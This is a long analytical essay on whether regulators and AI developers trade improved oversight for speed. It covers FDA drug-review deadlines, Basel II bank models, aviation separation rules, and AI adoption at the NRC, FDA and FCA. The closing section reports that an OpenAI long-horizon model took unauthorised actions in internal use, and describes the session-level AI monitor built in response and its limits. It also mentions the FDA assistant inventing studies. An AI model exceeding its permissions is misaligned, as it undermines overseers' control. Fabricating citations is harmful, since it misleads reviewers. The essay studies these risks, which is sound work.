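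The result depends on why the harm takes six months to appear. Some harms appear only after a certain amount of use. A widely used chatbot might, for example, give dangerous medical advice once in every million conversations. Twice as many releases would then reveal the fault in half the time, and exposure would be 2 × (3 + 1), or 8 units, which is better than before. Other harms take time to appear regardless of use, such as students failing to learn a skill, or an attacker waiting for the right moment to exploit a security flaw. Releasing faster does not reveal these any sooner, so more systems with the same fault are in use by the time anybody notices.

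## What happened when regulators were made faster before AI?

Regulators have used better oversight to justify greater speed or capacity before, without AI. The FDA did this with drug reviews after 1992, aviation authorities with the distance between aircraft from 1997, and banking supervisors with bank capital from 2007. The drug case has by far the most research, and researchers still disagree about whether patients were harmed.

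### Paying for faster drug reviews

By the late 1980s, a typical new drug took more than 12 years to go from first synthesis to approval in the United States, and the FDA's review accounted for about 2.6 of those years. Officials had reason to be slow, because everybody would hear about it if they approved a dangerous drug, whereas few people notice the patients who suffer when a good drug arrives late.

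In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which required companies to pay a fee with each application. The fee was $100,000 at first and $573,500 by 2004, and the FDA spent the money on more reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to finish 90% of its reviews on time. The limit was six months for "priority" drugs, which were expected to be a significant advance over existing treatments, and twelve months (later ten) for the rest.

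Average review time fell from 31 months for drugs approved between 1990 and 1992 to under 17 months for those approved between 1996 and 2001, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by the US health research agency AHRQ. Review times were already falling before the Act, and one team of economists attributed about two-thirds of the later decline to the Act.

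Faster drug reviews could have made patients more or less safe. *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, by Grabowski and Wang, explains this with a curve on which the risk left in approved drugs falls as review time rises. Extra reviewers lower the whole curve, because a review of any given length catches more. Deadlines move the agency along the curve, towards shorter reviews and more risk. The proposal to deploy AI faster because overseers have better tools has the same structure, so it matters which of the two effects was larger.

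### Did faster reviews make drugs more dangerous?

*The risk we bear* (Olson, 2008) found that drugs reviewed faster had more reported serious adverse reactions. Mary Olson, an economist at Tulane University, studied drugs approved from 1990 to 2001 and counted the serious reactions that doctors and patients reported to the FDA. AHRQ's summary gives a total of 96,751 reports for 310 drugs within two years of approval, including 17,797 that involved a death. A review ten months shorter was associated with 12% more serious reactions, 11% more hospitalisations and 11% more deaths. If that relation is causal, the fall in review time from 31 months to 17 would have raised serious reactions by about 17%. Once Olson allowed for review speed, the fees that drug companies paid the FDA made little difference.

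Grabowski and Wang studied 293 drugs approved between 1992 and 2002, using reports of serious reactions from each drug's launch year and the next two years. They found no significant link between review time and these reactions after allowing for sales, patient type, the drug's novelty and several other factors. They concluded that the deadlines had not made FDA reviewers take more risks.

Olson's results and Grabowski and Wang's are closer than their conclusions suggest. In one version of Grabowski and Wang's analysis, each month cut from a review was associated with about 0.6% more serious reactions, with a standard error of 0.4. A ten-month cut would therefore mean about 6% more, with a 95% range from a 2% fall to a 15% rise, which includes Olson's 12%. The same version gives about 10% more deaths for a ten-month cut, which is statistically significant and almost the same as Olson's figure.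 Grabowski and Wang attribute this to a few unusual drugs, because the effect was no longer significant when they used the logarithm of review time. They may be right, but their study does not rule out an effect as large as Olson's. Among drugs submitted after the Act, the estimated effect was close to zero, though the range was even wider.

Grabowski and Wang also controlled for how long a drug had been on sale abroad before its American launch. Drugs that reached Americans first had more reports of serious reactions, and a 12-month lag behind other countries was associated with about 20 fewer reports a year for an average drug. They thought this control helped to explain why their results differed from Olson's 2002 and 2004 papers. It can't explain the difference from her 2008 paper, which also controlled for launch lags, as well as for black-box warnings, the most serious kind of warning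 on an American drug label.

There is a case for not controlling for the launch lag. Faster American reviews are one reason the United States stopped trailing other countries, so part of the harm from speed may come through the shorter lag. Holding the lag constant removes that part from the estimate, so Grabowski and Wang's result answers the narrower question of whether reviewers miss more when they have less time to read the same evidence.

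The answer could plausibly be no. Clinical trials usually enrol several thousand people at most, so they normally miss a reaction that occurs in one patient in a thousand. Reviewers who spend another ten months on the same trial results will not find it either, but another year of use in Europe might reveal it.

The FDA probably spends longer on drugs that look dangerous, which would make long reviews appear riskier than they are and hide some of the harm from short ones. Grabowski and Wang found a hint of this among priority drugs, but it disappeared when they excluded eight outliers. One of them, the abortion drug Mifeprex, had spent 54 months in review amid political controversy.

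### Approvals just before the deadline

In a 2008 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, and found more safety problems in the first group. The FDA disputed their data. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* quotes an official who called the difference considerable and said a group inside the agency was trying to find its source.

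Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, showed that the deadlines changed the timing of FDA decisions. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in month six, when its deadline fell, as in month four. By month eight, the approval rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. For standard drugs, the rate peaked in month twelve, then in month ten after the deadline moved there. There were no such peaks before the Act. This is strong evidence that the deadlines, not the drugs, determined the timing.

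Among 337 drugs followed after approval, those that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with other drugs. The standard errors imply 95% ranges of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. The second range is so wide because withdrawals are rare. If 2 to 3% of the 337 drugs were withdrawn, that would be seven to ten drugs, and moving one or two of them from one group to the other could change the result.

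In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported that the 2012 data contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. When they corrected both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was among the FDA officials who had challenged the 2008 article, so the agency's side was defending its own record, but that doesn't make the corrections wrong.

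Approvals just before a deadline may also differ from others in ways that no data set records. Reviewers might settle the easy cases early and leave the difficult ones until just before the deadline. But the most difficult cases may miss the deadline, which would make the comparison group look worse. Carpenter and his colleagues matched drugs on the features they could observe, and acknowledged that this could not remove every such bias.

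The deadlines could plausibly have had a real effect. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that deadlines impaired consultation with outside advisers and led to a rush to finish drug labels at the end of a review. Drugs under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs had been. If the staff were right, the deadlines cut into the time for consultation and for wording warnings, which extra reviewers could not easily speed up.

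Carpenter and his colleagues estimate that each safety withdrawal was associated with 29,741 additional reports of reactions involving a death. They describe the estimate as only suggestive, and it warrants great caution because it is more than Olson counted for all 310 of her drugs in their first two years.

### Was the trade worth it?

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, asked whether the benefits of faster review outweighed the harm. They estimated how long each drug would have taken to review without the Act and used sales figures to value the earlier access. They estimated the combined gain to companies and patients at $18 billion to $31 billion, which they converted to 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. To estimate the harm, they assumed that the Act caused every safety withdrawal after 1992 and that the withdrawn drugs had done no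 good. This gave an "extreme upper bound" of about 56,000 life-years lost.

The gain is much larger than the harm on these figures, but both estimates are less certain than they seem. The gain is measured from sales rather than patients' health, and converting it to 180,000 to 310,000 life-years assumes that a year of life is worth $100,000. At $300,000, the highest value the authors mention, the same gain equals 60,000 to 103,000 life-years, and the lower end barely exceeds the bound on harm. That bound covers only the drugs that left the market, while most of the reactions that Olson attributes to faster reviews would have come from drugs that stayed on it.

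Still, nobody has shown that the Act did more harm than good, and even Carpenter and his colleagues say its net benefits may have been positive. Grabowski and Wang argue that returning to the old delays would bring few benefits and much harm, and patients with a fatal disease and no other treatment would probably agree.

If reviews had stayed as long as before, more reviewers should have made approved drugs safer. On that assumption, the offset share was about 100% if Grabowski and Wang are right that risk did not change, and higher if Olson is right. But if most of the old delay was files waiting for a reader, the extra staff may have removed the wait without adding scrutiny, leaving little safety gain to offset. No study separates these possibilities.

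Relaxing its review deadlines would have been awkward for the FDA. No law obliged it to meet them, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* pointed out, but missing them could have cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees. By 2006 fees supplied 42.5% of its drug centre's budget. A report from the National Academies found that the centre had used its new staff largely to shorten reviews. In 2008, sixteen years after the Act, the agency began to relax the deadlines and authorised managers to miss one if necessary.

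Monitoring after approval did not speed up along with approvals. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA stronger powers to order studies of drugs already on sale and to change their safety labels. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that, across 560 drugs, the overall time to the first safety action did not change significantly, although some kinds of action came earlier. The physician Sidney Wolfe (2014) pointed to a new study in which black-box warnings and safety withdrawals had become more common since the user-fee Act, and noted that the FDA's drug centre was receiving $760 million from industry that year. Better detection could also increase warnings, so this trend is weaker evidence than the comparisons between drugs.

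### Banks that measured their own risk

Bank supervisors made a similar exchange with capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under the first international agreement, Basel I, a bank had to hold capital worth 8% of almost any loan to a company, however risky the borrower. Basel II, which Germany applied from 2007, let banks estimate each borrower's chance of default with their own statistical models, once a supervisor had approved the models, and hold less capital against safer loans.

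Under the flat rule, a €100 loan required €8 of capital. If the bank's model put the risk at half the standard weight, the bank needed only €4 and could lend twice as much on the same capital. Better risk measurement therefore allowed more lending, and the bank that measured the risk also profited from the loans.

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig examined the result with German loan records in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. Banks moved to the new approach one portfolio at a time, so the researchers could compare loans under the two sets of rules during the same period. The models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans under the model-based approach defaulted more often and lost more money, yet banks had to hold less capital against them. Large banks, which could afford the models, expanded their lending at the expense of smaller ones.

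Banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk their models had underestimated, so they seem to have known about the risk. The underreporting was also worse at banks that had more to gain from it. Both findings are evidence against a more innocent explanation, which is that German banks adopted the models just as the financial crisis began, and a model built on calm years will underestimate defaults in a bad one.

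The Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, had wanted to keep the total capital in the system about the same while matching it better to risk. In 2017 it agreed that a bank's total risk-weighted assets under its own models may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard approach gives. For a bank made up entirely of loans like the one above, this floor would raise the capital for each loan from €4 to €5.80. Banks can still save capital by measuring risk better, but the floor limits how much they can save, however good they claim their models are.

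### Halving the distance between aircraft

For decades, aircraft above 29,000 feet had to stay 2,000 feet apart vertically, twice the distance required lower down, because altimeters work from air pressure and become less precise in thin air. As altimeters improved, airlines wanted the separation halved. This would raise the number of usable cruising levels between 29,000 and 41,000 feet from seven to thirteen, so more aircraft could fly at the heights where they burn least fuel.

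The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for air travel, set an acceptable level of risk before anyone reduced the vertical separation between aircraft. Collisions caused by losing that separation, for any reason, should produce no more than 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. Errors in the height-keeping equipment could account for no more than half of that, or one fatal accident in 400 million hours. Mathematicians then estimated the risk from how often aircraft would pass one another, how likely they were to overlap sideways and how likely their height errors were to close the vertical gap.

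The equipment limits came from that calculation. In an approved group of aircraft, the average altimeter error could be no more than 80 feet, and the average plus three standard deviations no more than 200 feet. Two aircraft that were each 200 feet off, toward each other, would still be 600 feet apart.

An altimeter fault is hard for the crew or the controller to notice, because the aircraft's transponder sends the controller the same wrong height that the crew sees. Regional monitoring agencies therefore measure aircraft's true height independently, using either ground stations that receive their radio signals or satellite-navigation units on board. Airlines must correct aircraft that fail these checks or keep them out of the airspace. Controllers also return to 2,000 feet of vertical separation around an aircraft that reports an equipment failure, and can do so for a whole area in severe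 turbulence.

The authorities introduced the change by region, starting over the North Atlantic in 1997 and reaching Europe in 2002 and North America in 2005. The equipment has generally met its target. The larger problem has been human error, such as a crew that climbs without clearance or a controller who forgets to pass on a change of level. Because of such errors, monitors have at times estimated the total risk to be above the target in some regions, including the North Atlantic. In 2006, a Boeing 737 and a business jet collided over Brazil while flying towards each other at 37,000 feet, killing 154 people, and the altimeters were not to blame.

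Satellite positioning made height errors more dangerous, because it keeps aircraft so close to the centre of their route that two at the same height by mistake are more likely to collide than when navigation was less precise. Over the North Atlantic, pilots now fly up to two nautical miles to the right of the centre line, partly to make such collisions less likely. The authorities responded to the excess risk with measures like this one and kept the reduced separation.

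### What kept one trade under control

| | Drug review | Bank capital | Aircraft separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What improved | Number of reviewers | Measurement of loan risk | Altimeters |
| What it bought | Much shorter reviews | Less capital and more lending | Six more cruising levels |
| Limit set in advance | On review time, not on harm | A capital formula, with the banks' own estimates as inputs | On fatal accidents per flight hour |
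| Who measured the risk | The FDA, mostly from voluntary reports | The banks, with approval from supervisors | Monitoring agencies, independently of the aircraft's own instruments |
| How to reverse it | Miss deadlines, at some risk to the agency's income | Raise more capital, or lend less | Exclude an aircraft, or restore 2,000 feet in an area |

Aviation authorities also used up much of their safety gain. If they had kept the old separation with the new altimeters, the risk from faulty equipment would have been far below the target. The difference is that they had decided how much risk they would accept and could estimate how much was left. Congress set targets for the FDA's speed but none for the harm from approved drugs, so the two sides were still arguing sixteen years later about whether the harm had risen. Banks had a safety rule, but they supplied the risk estimates themselves and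 gained when those were low.

Reversal was also easier in aviation because it could be done on a small scale. A regulator can ground one aircraft without stopping other traffic, but a bank that has already made loans with less capital behind them can't quickly get the money back, especially in a crisis, when it most needs the missing capital.

Even the aviation target limits only the risk per step, measured as accidents per flight hour, so the risk per year can still grow with traffic. The target was feasible only because aviation experts knew they were trying to prevent collisions and could measure the height errors that cause them during ordinary flights, before any collision happened. Drug regulators in 1992 could not have listed the side effects they would miss. They could still have counted new black-box warnings and agreed on a number at which the deadlines would lengthen, but the Act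 contained no such trigger.

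## What has happened at regulators that now use AI?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's civilian reactors, has sharply shortened its reviews while its staff began using AI. It regularly publishes figures on reviews, staffing and inspections, so outsiders can check some of what changed. But over the same two years the NRC also received new deadlines, began rewriting most of its rules and lost a sixth of its staff, so the shorter reviews alone don't show what AI can do.

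### The deadlines came first

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300. It gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor and at most 12 months to decide whether an existing plant can keep operating. The agency also had 18 months to rewrite its regulations. The order attributed the industry's decline to slow regulation and set a goal of quadrupling US nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050.

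POWER Magazine (2026) reports that the order gives the NRC a financial reason to meet its deadlines. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order directed it to cap the fees it may recover, so the agency loses income when a review runs long. User fees put the FDA under similar pressure after 1992.

None of this depended on AI. The NRC's internal chatbot, SimplifAI, started in August 2025, three months after the order. The government set the pace first and the tools followed, and the software company in the code-review study also set its output target first. Someone who wants faster AI deployment might argue for the reverse order, in which better tools justify a faster permitted pace.

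### How much faster the reviews became

By May 2026 the NRC had renewed the licence of the Robinson plant in South Carolina in under 12 months, its fastest review of a second renewal, which lets a plant run beyond 60 years. In September it approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small modular reactor, after 14 months. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion piece that praises the agency, compares this with an earlier estimate of 36 months for the same permit. It also notes that the NRC took nearly four years to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, when it had about 4,000 employees. The Vogtle comparison overstates how much faster the NRC has become, because that licence covered operation as well as construction, and the BWRX-300's owner still has to apply for permission to run it.

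Whether a review is "ahead of schedule" also depends on which schedule the agency uses. In February 2026 it licensed a fuel factory in Tennessee 3.5 months ahead of a May 2026 target. NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) shows that staff had moved that target from June 2025 after the company changed its design, so the licence came eight months later than the earlier plan. Even with these allowances, reviews have become much shorter.

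### What AI contributed

In June 2026 Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer and deputy chief AI officer, said that AI was shortening reviews. Graham (2026) reported that it was saving months, in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*.

Other accounts suggest a smaller role. In their AI inventories for 2025, the US health department listed nearly 450 uses and the NRC listed four. In FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026), Sall said her agency had grouped many uses under a few headings, but that most were still pilots. SimplifAI, which runs on an OpenAI model, answers staff questions from the NRC's own documents. In February 2026 staff were still discussing with a national laboratory how AI might help with power uprates (requests to raise a reactor's output). As late as September, the chief AI officer, Caroline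 Carusone, said the agency was "exploring" AI in licensing, rulemaking and inspections, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*.

If gathering information took half of staff time at the NRC, as it reportedly did at the FDA, then even AI that made it instant would cut a 36-month review only to 18 months, not 14. Several other changes at the NRC could also have shortened reviews, and most of them are unrelated to AI.

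| Change at the NRC | When | Uses AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines of 18 and 12 months | May 2025 | No |
| SimplifAI chatbot | August 2025 | Yes |
| "Graded" reviews with target hours | October 2025 | No |
| Short environmental assessments for some licence renewals | In use by March 2026 | No |
| New licensing framework for advanced reactors | March 2026 | No |
| Sorting of public comments by software | In use by May 2026 | Yes |
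| Reuse of other departments' test data | October 2026 | No |

Under the graded approach, reviewers focus on the issues that matter most for safety, rely more on precedent and work to a target number of hours. The approach covers licence amendments and exemptions but not licence renewals, so it can't explain the Robinson record. The short environmental assessments can't explain it either, because Robinson received a full environmental impact statement.

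AI probably made a minor contribution up to the middle of 2026, though Sall's claim may prove right for particular reviews. Testing it would require comparing similar applications that staff reviewed with and without AI. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the deadlines' effects to AI, because the two were introduced within three months of each other.

### Fewer staff and more applications

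The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the NRC's staffing in September 2026. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power*, the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. Freedom Bunker, which quotes further from the audit, puts the fall at 16%, from 2,957 people to 2,477. It also reports that NRC officials told the auditors that efficiency measures could reduce the agency's needs by about 300 full-time posts. If they are right, the NRC is using some of the saved time to operate with fewer staff instead of to increase scrutiny.

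The rest could go to a larger caseload, because the NRC expects many more applications for advanced reactors. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* describes a test in which the Department of Energy used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, which would normally take a team four to six weeks.

If applications rose by a fifth while staff stayed 16% below the old level, each application would get about 30% less staff time. AI and the other reforms would then have to remove about 30% of the work on each application, all of it routine, to leave as much time for judgement as before.

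The loss of experience may matter more than the loss of hours. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a Senate hearing in May that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months, including many senior executives and specialists, and had added 59 (Bloomberg Government, *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work*, 2026). He warned that "interns and fellows" would replace the most experienced people, and that the agency would eventually ask the remaining staff for more than they could do. An inexperienced reviewer is less likely to notice when a 1985 precedent found by a chatbot doesn't fit the case.

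The NRC may struggle to rebuild that experience. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* reports that the agency's inspector general found that hiring takes 148 days on average and that a third of employees could already retire. Congress gave the NRC new powers over hiring, pay and bonuses in 2024. By July 2026 it had used them only to pay $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people. GAO also found that the agency had repeatedly delayed the planning tool meant to show which staff it needs.

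Most of the people GAO interviewed for the audit said they were not worried about the NRC's ability to ensure safety. But half of the outside stakeholders had hired former NRC staff, and some of them presumably want licences, so their confidence is weaker evidence than a measure of errors would be. Freedom Bunker quotes the auditors as saying it was "too soon to assess" the streamlining. The NRC had dismissed only four people, and Freedom Bunker adds that new hires outnumbered departures again by spring. Part of that recovery may be temporary, because the NRC hired 10 people and lost 173 in the first three months of 2026, and about 50 student interns were due to start by the end of May.

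More cuts may follow at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* (2026) reports that the White House's 2027 budget would remove 196 posts, or 7% of the workforce, and cut funding for the NRC's inspector general by 24.2%. The inspector general's office, which looks for the agency's mistakes, lists reform "while ensuring regulatory integrity" as the agency's first management challenge. The executive order also told the NRC to shrink its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, to the legal minimum. The agency expected to use about 16 full-time staff on the committee's work in 2026, although its budget allowed for 24.

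### Reusing other departments' data

In October 2026 the NRC finished a rule that lets companies reuse test data and analysis from reactor demonstrations run by the Departments of Energy and Defense. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency expects faster reviews and the capacity to do more of them. The plan is to use the saved time to do more reviews, and it doesn't depend on AI.

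The agency received nearly 140 comments. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the reactor start-ups Valar Atomics and Deep Fission supported the rule. The Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy bodies in Oregon and New York were sceptical. Opponents argued that military or Energy Department data may be classified, which would prevent civilian reviewers and the public from fully examining it. They also feared that the departments' accepted levels of risk and containment arrangements differ from those of commercial plants.

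The NRC replied that the rule changes no safety requirement and that its staff will still review every application independently, and it added a subsection to say so. When senators asked in May how the agency would check the validity of the borrowed data, its chairman, Ho Nieh, did not answer directly. He said the NRC would not repeat a fuel test that the Energy Department had already done, but would see how the results met its requirements. That is sensible if the test was sound, but otherwise the same mistake would affect both the demonstration and the commercial licence, much as two AI reviewers can miss the same error.

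The assurance about unchanged requirements applies only to this rule, not to the whole overhaul. *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the NRC has proposed narrower environmental reviews and a change to a radiation protection rule. In July it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026). The agency normally handles three to six rules a year and takes five to seven years over each. In May 2026 it had 33 under way and hoped to finish many within two years. Some of the old requirements may well have been excessive, but anyone who later measures the agency's safety record will have to separate the effects of looser requirements from those of faster reviews.

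The public also has less say than before, because the short environmental assessments don't include the public meeting or the comment period on a draft that come with a full impact statement. Nieh told reporters that people who want to object can instead use the formal hearing process at the start of a case. That process is harder to use without a lawyer, and people have to enter it before they can read the agency's analysis.

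### Inspections found fewer problems

The NRC's inspectors recorded 466 findings at operating reactors in 2023, 489 in 2024 and 299 in 2025. A finding is a shortcoming in how a plant operates, and inspectors grade each one by its importance for safety. The 39% drop in 2025 was entirely in "Green" findings, the least serious grade. "White" findings, the next grade up, rose from four to six, but these numbers are too small to show a trend.

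Several explanations are possible. A 43-day government shutdown interrupted inspections in autumn 2025, but inspectors still completed 95.9% of the year's routine programme. The shutdown may also have delayed reports, and the NRC counts a finding in the year when it issues the report. Plants may have become safer, or inspectors may have looked less closely or set a higher bar for recording a problem. The total alone doesn't show which of these explanations apply.

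Future totals will be even harder to interpret. The NRC is revising the test for whether a problem is serious enough to record, and expects to record fewer findings as a result. It has also moved its engineering inspections, and the team inspections of how well plants find and fix their own faults, to a three-year cycle. These changes follow from the executive order and a 2024 law, not from AI. The commissioners told staff that the smaller programme must still catch any decline as early as possible, and staff dropped a plan to shorten their accounts of Green findings, but the number of findings could still fall while plants became less safe.

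In May 2025, GAO sent the NRC nine priority recommendations in areas including advanced reactor licensing and the use of risk information in decisions. A year later, the NRC had implemented none of them (GAO, 2026), which is another reason for caution.

### The FDA's assistant and live trials

The FDA has adopted AI much faster than the NRC. Jeremy Walsh, its chief AI officer, says that about 1% of staff regularly used generative AI in early 2025 and more than 80% do now. The agency's internal assistant, Elsa, reads, writes and summarises documents. The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials* reports that early pilots cut some administrative tasks from ten days to 20 minutes.

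The agency made this change after heavy layoffs in early 2025, so some of the time saved probably makes up for lost staff. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said that savings of at least $120 million a year would help rehire up to 3,000 scientists. That would put some of the gain back into human judgement, but $120 million is only $40,000 a year for each of 3,000 scientists, so the agency would also need other funding.

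Several FDA employees told CNN in 2025 that Elsa invented studies and misrepresented research, and Walsh acknowledged that, like other language models, it can produce false statements. Skadden reports that the FDA has since built a system for testing language models against its own data, but that answers can vary from one query to the next. Drug reviewers must either give up part of the time saved to check every citation or risk relying on a study that does not exist.

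The agency has also begun to monitor some clinical trials as they happen. AstraZeneca and Amgen are the first companies to send it live data, so officials can see a patient's fever or a shrinking tumour without waiting for the final submission. Walsh estimates that this could cut the total length of trials by 20 to 40%, and says that safety standards will not fall. The scheme is a pilot, so the time saving is a forecast.

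Whether shorter trials would make drugs riskier depends on which part gets shorter. Makary says that paperwork and administration take up about 45% of the time between the first phase of testing and the application for approval. A cut of 20 to 40% could therefore come entirely from this work, and doctors would observe every patient for as long as before. Live data might even reveal a dangerous reaction sooner.

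If companies instead observed patients for less time, they would miss more harm. Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug for two years each, and it causes a serious reaction once in every 2,000 patient-years. About three cases should occur during the trial, with a 5% chance of none. If the same patients take it for 30% less time, the expected number falls to 2.1 and the chance of none rises to 12%.

AI also helps the FDA decide where to send inspectors. In May 2026 the agency announced a pilot in which software identifies low-risk facilities for one-day screening visits. This could improve safety if inspectors spend the days they save at riskier sites. But if the software mislabels a dangerous factory as low-risk, that factory would get a shorter visit than before.

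### Britain's "agentic regulator"

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises Britain's financial firms, plans to use AI mainly to watch more firms rather than to speed up approvals. National Law Review (2026) reports that the FCA intends to become an "agentic regulator", with AI agents that would carry out parts of its supervision. The "first responder" agent that Rathi described will supervise transaction reports from around 9,000 small firms in wholesale markets, where the agency's data grow by a billion rows a day. The FCA is also building tools to oversee the 60,000 legal and accounting firms that will come under its anti-money-laundering supervision in 2028.

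Officials say this will free supervisors for more complex work, but the extra 60,000 firms will use up some of the time saved, as extra applications would at the NRC. Britain's competition authority also uses AI to scan public contracts for signs of bid-rigging, a search too large for its staff to do by hand.

The plan follows the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA published earlier in 2026. The review recommended AI-assisted supervision, but advised the FCA to adjust its "supervisory tolerances, materiality thresholds and risk appetite" so that closer monitoring does not discourage innovation, competition or "proportionate risk-taking". This means the FCA should consider tolerating more of the problems it finds as its monitoring improves. Of the three agencies' plans, this comes closest to an explicit case for giving up some of the benefit of better oversight.

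The advice may sacrifice little safety if the FCA stops pursuing only trivial breaches. Suppose firms commit 900 minor breaches that each do 1 unit of harm and 100 serious ones that each do 50. Supervisors who catch a tenth of each kind deal with 590 units of harm in 100 cases. If AI helps them catch half, they deal with 2,950 units in 500 cases. If they then ignore the minor breaches, they deal with 2,500 units in 50 cases. They give up 450 of the 2,360 units they could have gained, an offset share of about 19%, and firms face half as many cases as before AI.

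That holds only if firms don't respond. Once they know that the FCA ignores minor breaches, they may commit more of them. If the FCA also raised its risk appetite, it would accept serious risks that it used to challenge, and the offset share could be much larger.

### The data that would show an offset

Faster work is well documented at the NRC and, for some tasks, at the FDA, but the effects on safety are mostly not documented yet. The FCA's tools are too new for there to be good evidence on either speed or safety. Several kinds of data could show whether these agencies are losing part of the safety gain.

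The NRC bills by the hour, so its fees give a rough measure of the effort it puts into a review. TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming was the first commercial advanced reactor to win a construction permit in decades. The NRC expected that review to cost $13.0 million and had billed $8.9 million for work up to December 2025. The bills don't separate time spent searching from time spent on judgement. If total hours fell while hours of judgement held steady, the agency would have saved only routine work, but a fall in judgement time per application would be an early warning of risk compensation.

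Accidents are too rare to reveal much about reactor licensing, and a reactor that gets its construction permit in 2026 will not run for years. Errors in approved designs would appear sooner. Useful measures include the number of faults inspectors find during construction and how often the agency has to reopen a safety question it had settled. Inspection findings would help if staff also graded a sample of problems by the old criteria, so that findings from 2027 could be compared with those from 2024.

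Reports of drug reactions would give an answer earlier. Olson counted reports from the first two years after each drug's approval, so equivalent counts for drugs approved in 2026 will be complete in 2028. Researchers would need the FDA to disclose which reviews relied on Elsa and how long each took. They could then compare new warnings and withdrawals across those reviews, adjusting for the type of drug. For the one-day inspections, the simplest check is how often sites that the software rated low-risk later have to recall a product. The FCA could count the serious abuses that its agents missed and that complaints or whistle-blowers later revealed.

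## Have AI developers traded better safeguards for speed?

AI companies decide for themselves when a safeguard is good enough to go ahead, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published unusually detailed accounts of several such decisions. An episode counts as evidence of risk compensation if a safeguard improved, the developer then went further or faster than it otherwise would have, and the improvement was the reason. The second condition is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe the pace the company would have chosen without the better safeguard.

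The best available substitute for knowing what a company would have done without a better safeguard is its earlier plan. If a developer stops work to repair its safeguards and then resumes that plan, it has only returned to its earlier pace. It has sped up because of a safeguard when it relies on the improvement to build or release something it would otherwise have held back. Some cases fit neither description, because the developer slowed down or because it sped up for another reason.

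A company that adds safeguards and returns to its old pace can still end up accepting more risk than it originally chose. Suppose a company believes that its work carries 5 units of risk a year, then learns from an accident that the true figure is 10. If new safeguards bring the risk down to 5, the company can return to its old pace and run the risk it always meant to accept. If they bring it down only to 8, returning to that pace means accepting 3 units more than it intended. Companies don't publish such figures, so outsiders can usually see that a company has returned to its old pace but not how much risk remains.

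### Training on human feedback

Trammell's example of compensation by AI companies is training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. But this training made models more useful as well as more reliable. In OpenAI's tests in 2022, people preferred a small model's answers after this training to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. A company that released such a model soon afterwards may simply have had a better product to sell. OpenAI had also been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020 without this training, so it did not regard the training as essential for every release. It is plausible that the training led companies to release models faster, but nobody has demonstrated it. Records of why managers approved particular releases would be much better evidence than the order of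 events.

### Pauses that ended when safeguards improved

The evidence from 2026 is better because the companies explained why they stopped and why they started again. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes the first case. OpenAI had given some of its staff a model that could work alone for very long periods, and the model took unauthorised actions that existing tests had not covered. The company withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over longer sessions, and built an AI monitor that reviews a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then restored limited access.

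OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI regained only part of its earlier pace, since access remained limited. The evidence that this was safe is thin, because the set was small and, as OpenAI notes, the model may not repeat the same action in a replay. OpenAI has also been tuning its deliberately cautious first version to interrupt less often. If the tuning removes only false alarms, it does not reduce safety. But a company could also weaken protection at this point without anyone outside noticing.

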